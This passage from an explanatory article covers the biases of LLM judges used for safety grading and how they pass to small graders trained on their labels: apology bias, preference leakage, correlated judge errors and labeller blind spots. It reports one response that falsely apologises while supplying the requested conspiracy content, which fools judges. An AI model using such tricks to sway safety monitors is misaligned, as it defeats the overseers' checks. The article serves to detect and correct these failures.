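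Hu and colleagues proved that their method reaches the best scores in this example and that matching the teacher never does. The practical gain is small here because the student would be right only 53.1% of the time even with the best scores, compared with 51.9% with the scores it learns from the teacher.

The guarantee also improves slowly. The bound on the remaining error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the developer in the running example used all 400 human labels on this method, one per round, the student would have to produce about 242,000 trial verdicts on unlabelled items. That may be practical for a small grader, but 400 rounds might not be enough to make the bound small.

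The main assumption is that the same correction works on both the source and target items. If the labelled outputs are all in standard English, a developer may learn nothing from them about the expressions that the teacher misreads in the dialect. Hu and colleagues' bound includes a term for corrections that transfer imperfectly, but a developer can't calculate that term without the correct verdicts on the target items. Hu and colleagues present only theory and leave tests on language models to future research.

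### Apologies and other surface features

The dialect example is invented, but researchers have measured other systematic errors in large models that grade safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 models from five families to judge which of two responses was safer, or whether they were equally safe. The researchers added features to the responses that should not affect safety, such as an opening apology, a fake source, or a closing offer of more help. They also made responses wordier and swapped their order.

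In the first test, each judge compared a response with a copy that had one added feature, and the right answer was always a tie. In the second, the judges compared responses from two AI models, and the researchers measured how much one model's win rate changed when all its responses had the feature. The table shows some of the results in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the judge favoured the apology or the response in first place.

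| Judge | Apology, identical responses | Apology, two models | Order, two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 4 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 |

The first test exaggerates the problem, because two nearly identical responses give a judge little else to compare. But a 15-point shift between two models is large enough to reverse many comparisons. The apology was also plainly false. In the paper's example, the response says the chatbot can't answer and then gives the full list of conspiracy tweets the user asked for. Fake sources lowered win rates by up to 8 points, while wordiness and offers of more help changed them by 2 points at most.

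These results also show how bias differs from random error. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran GPT-4 Turbo twice on the same comparisons, 5.7% of its votes changed, but the win rates moved by only 0.5 points because most of the changes cancelled out. An apology usually pushes the verdict in the same direction, so its effect doesn't cancel out.

A judge with such a bias can still agree well with people. If 80% of the safe responses in a test set contain an apology, a judge can often agree with people just by looking for apologies. The same happens with a concept such as "longer than 300 words" when every unsafe example is long. Larger models in the study generally agreed with people more often than smaller ones, but were not consistently less sensitive to surface features.

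A small grader could easily learn this bias from its teacher's labels, because an apology is a short, common phrase that even a word-counting model can detect. In the second test, the smaller model was more sensitive to apologies in four of the five model families. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that training small models on the outputs of larger ones may have reinforced the bias, but they did not test this.

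Paired rewrites would reveal whether a small grader favors outputs that apologize. The developer can add an apology to 50 outputs that people have labelled unsafe and grade both versions. The apology doesn't make the content any safer, so the rewrites need no new labels. Suppose ten verdicts change from "unsafe" to "safe" and none changes the other way. If the changes were random, all ten would go in the same direction only about 0.2% of the time. The developer can then run the same pairs through the teacher to see whether the small grader learned the bias from it.

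### When a judge grades text that resembles its own

Many developers train chatbots on text written by a large model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that a model acting as a judge tends to favour chatbots trained on its own text. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies against each other on two public benchmarks.

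The preference leakage score measures how much more each judge favours its own student than the other judge does. If each of two judges gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other's student 40%, the score is 20%. With Mistral 7B as the student, the average scores were:

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's text, same prompts | 19.3% |
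| Writer trained on the judge's text, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score rose steadily with the share of training text that came from the judge's model, and there was no safe threshold. The smallest students in each family scored highest. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn features that recur often, such as formatting.

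Style seems to explain part of the bias. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' responses, but a small BERT classifier identified which of the three students wrote a response 82% of the time. Asking a judge whether it recognizes a text is therefore a poor test for this bias.

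In the running example, leakage could occur if the chatbot under test had learned from text the teacher wrote. The teacher might then grade it too leniently, and the small grader would learn from those labels. The effect may be weaker for safety criteria than for general quality, since Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. By that reasoning, the criterion "contains a message the user could send" should be less vulnerable than "is harmful". However, nobody has measured leakage in safety grading.

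To check for leakage, the developer can have a teacher from another model family regrade a sample, then have people label the outputs on which the two teachers disagree, since disagreement alone doesn't show which teacher is wrong. Human labels can also help correct the bias. On comparisons that people had already judged, GPT-4 made more errors in favour of its students than against them, by 17.8 points. Adjusting its scores with a separate labelled set reduced this gap to 7.3 points, but with a prompt meant to reduce the bias, the gap was 18.3 points.

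However, a teacher from another family may share the first one's preferences. The leakage score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero for both student models. This could mean that neither judge was biased towards its own student, or that both preferred the same style.

### Why several judges may amount to one

Suppose three judges each miss 10% of violations, and the developer takes the majority verdict. If their errors are independent, at least two judges miss the same violation only 2.8% of the time, so the panel's recall is 97.2%. If they all miss the same violations, recall is only 90%. Each judge misses 40% of the dialect violations, so all three would wrongly label such a violation "safe" 6.4% of the time if their errors were independent and 40% of the time if they shared the blind spot.

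More generally, if $k$ equally accurate judges have errors with correlation $\rho$ between every pair, averaging their verdicts reduces random error only as much as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two.

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, developed a way to detect such dependence from the models' answers alone. Agreement on right answers says little, because competent models will all find them. Shared failures are more informative, but two unrelated models may both fail a hard question. The researchers therefore estimate each question's difficulty from the other models' failures, and compare how often two models fail together with what that difficulty predicts:

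$$\text{BEI} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-d_t)^w\,\big(Y_{i,t}Y_{j,t} - p_{i,t}\,p_{j,t}\big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of questions and $d_t$ is the share of the other models that fail question $t$. $Y_{i,t}$ is 1 if model $i$ fails the question and 0 otherwise, and $p_{i,t}$ is its expected probability of failing a question that hard. The weight $w$ is larger for easy questions, where a shared failure is more surprising. A second measure checks whether two models choose the same wrong option more often than its popularity with other models would predict.

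The audit found significant dependence among 18 models from six families, both within and between families, including among recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models. A teacher from a different company is therefore not automatically an independent check.

Kuai and colleagues then used three of the models as judges. When a judge's failures overlapped more with those of the model it was grading, a smaller share of the answers it accepted from that model were right. The correlation was about 0.5 on law and business questions and 0.45 on mathematics. This doesn't prove that shared failures cause the judge's mistakes, because part of the correlation may reflect how good the graded models were. Weaker models have more failures to share, and they also give the judge more wrong answers to accept. For example, if a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, 96% of the answers it accepts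 will be right when the model answers 90% of questions correctly, but only 75% when the model answers half correctly.

The researchers also gave less weight to judges that depended on each other or on the model they were grading. This raised the panel's accuracy to 88.2%, from 84.7% with a majority vote. Weighting the judges by accuracy alone gave 88.1%, so accounting for dependence added almost nothing. All the questions had definite answers, and none concerned safety grading.

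Combining judges with opposite biases can reduce some errors more than others. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant formed a panel from Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because Claude favoured the response shown second and Llama the one shown first. The panel was less sensitive to surface features than the others they tried, but order and apologies still affected its verdicts. Claude and Llama both strongly favoured apologies when the responses were otherwise identical, and together they could outvote the third judge.

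Before relying on a second teacher, the developer in the running example can check the reference set for violations that both teachers miss. Suppose each teacher misses 6 of the same 30 violations. If their errors were independent, they would share about one miss. Five shared misses would be a strong sign of dependence, unless those outputs were the hardest to grade. The developer can check whether they were by having several other models grade them.

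### Whose standard the labels teach

All these checks depend on human labels, and the labellers can miss the same violations as the teacher. Suppose the labellers in the dialect example also read the threatening expressions as harmless. They would then label only the 276 dialect violations that the teacher catches as unsafe. Measured recall on the dialect would be 100% for both the teacher and a small grader that copied it.

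Hiring more labellers at random would not fix this. If one labeller in ten understands the expressions and three random labellers vote on each output, those who understand will form a majority on only 2.8% of outputs. In nearly every other case, the small grader learns from the majority label that the threat is safe. The developer needs to send dialect outputs to people who know the dialect, and to keep the individual votes so that a minority's objections stay visible.

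Raters sometimes disagree because they apply different standards, not because they misunderstood the output. In the DICES data, groups of raters who read the same conversations differed over which chatbot responses were unsafe. If a developer hires mostly from one group, the small grader learns that group's standard and will agree closely with a reference set labelled by the same people. The developer can find such differences by having people from several groups label the same outputs. The policy's owners can then choose the standard, so that it doesn't depend on who was hired.
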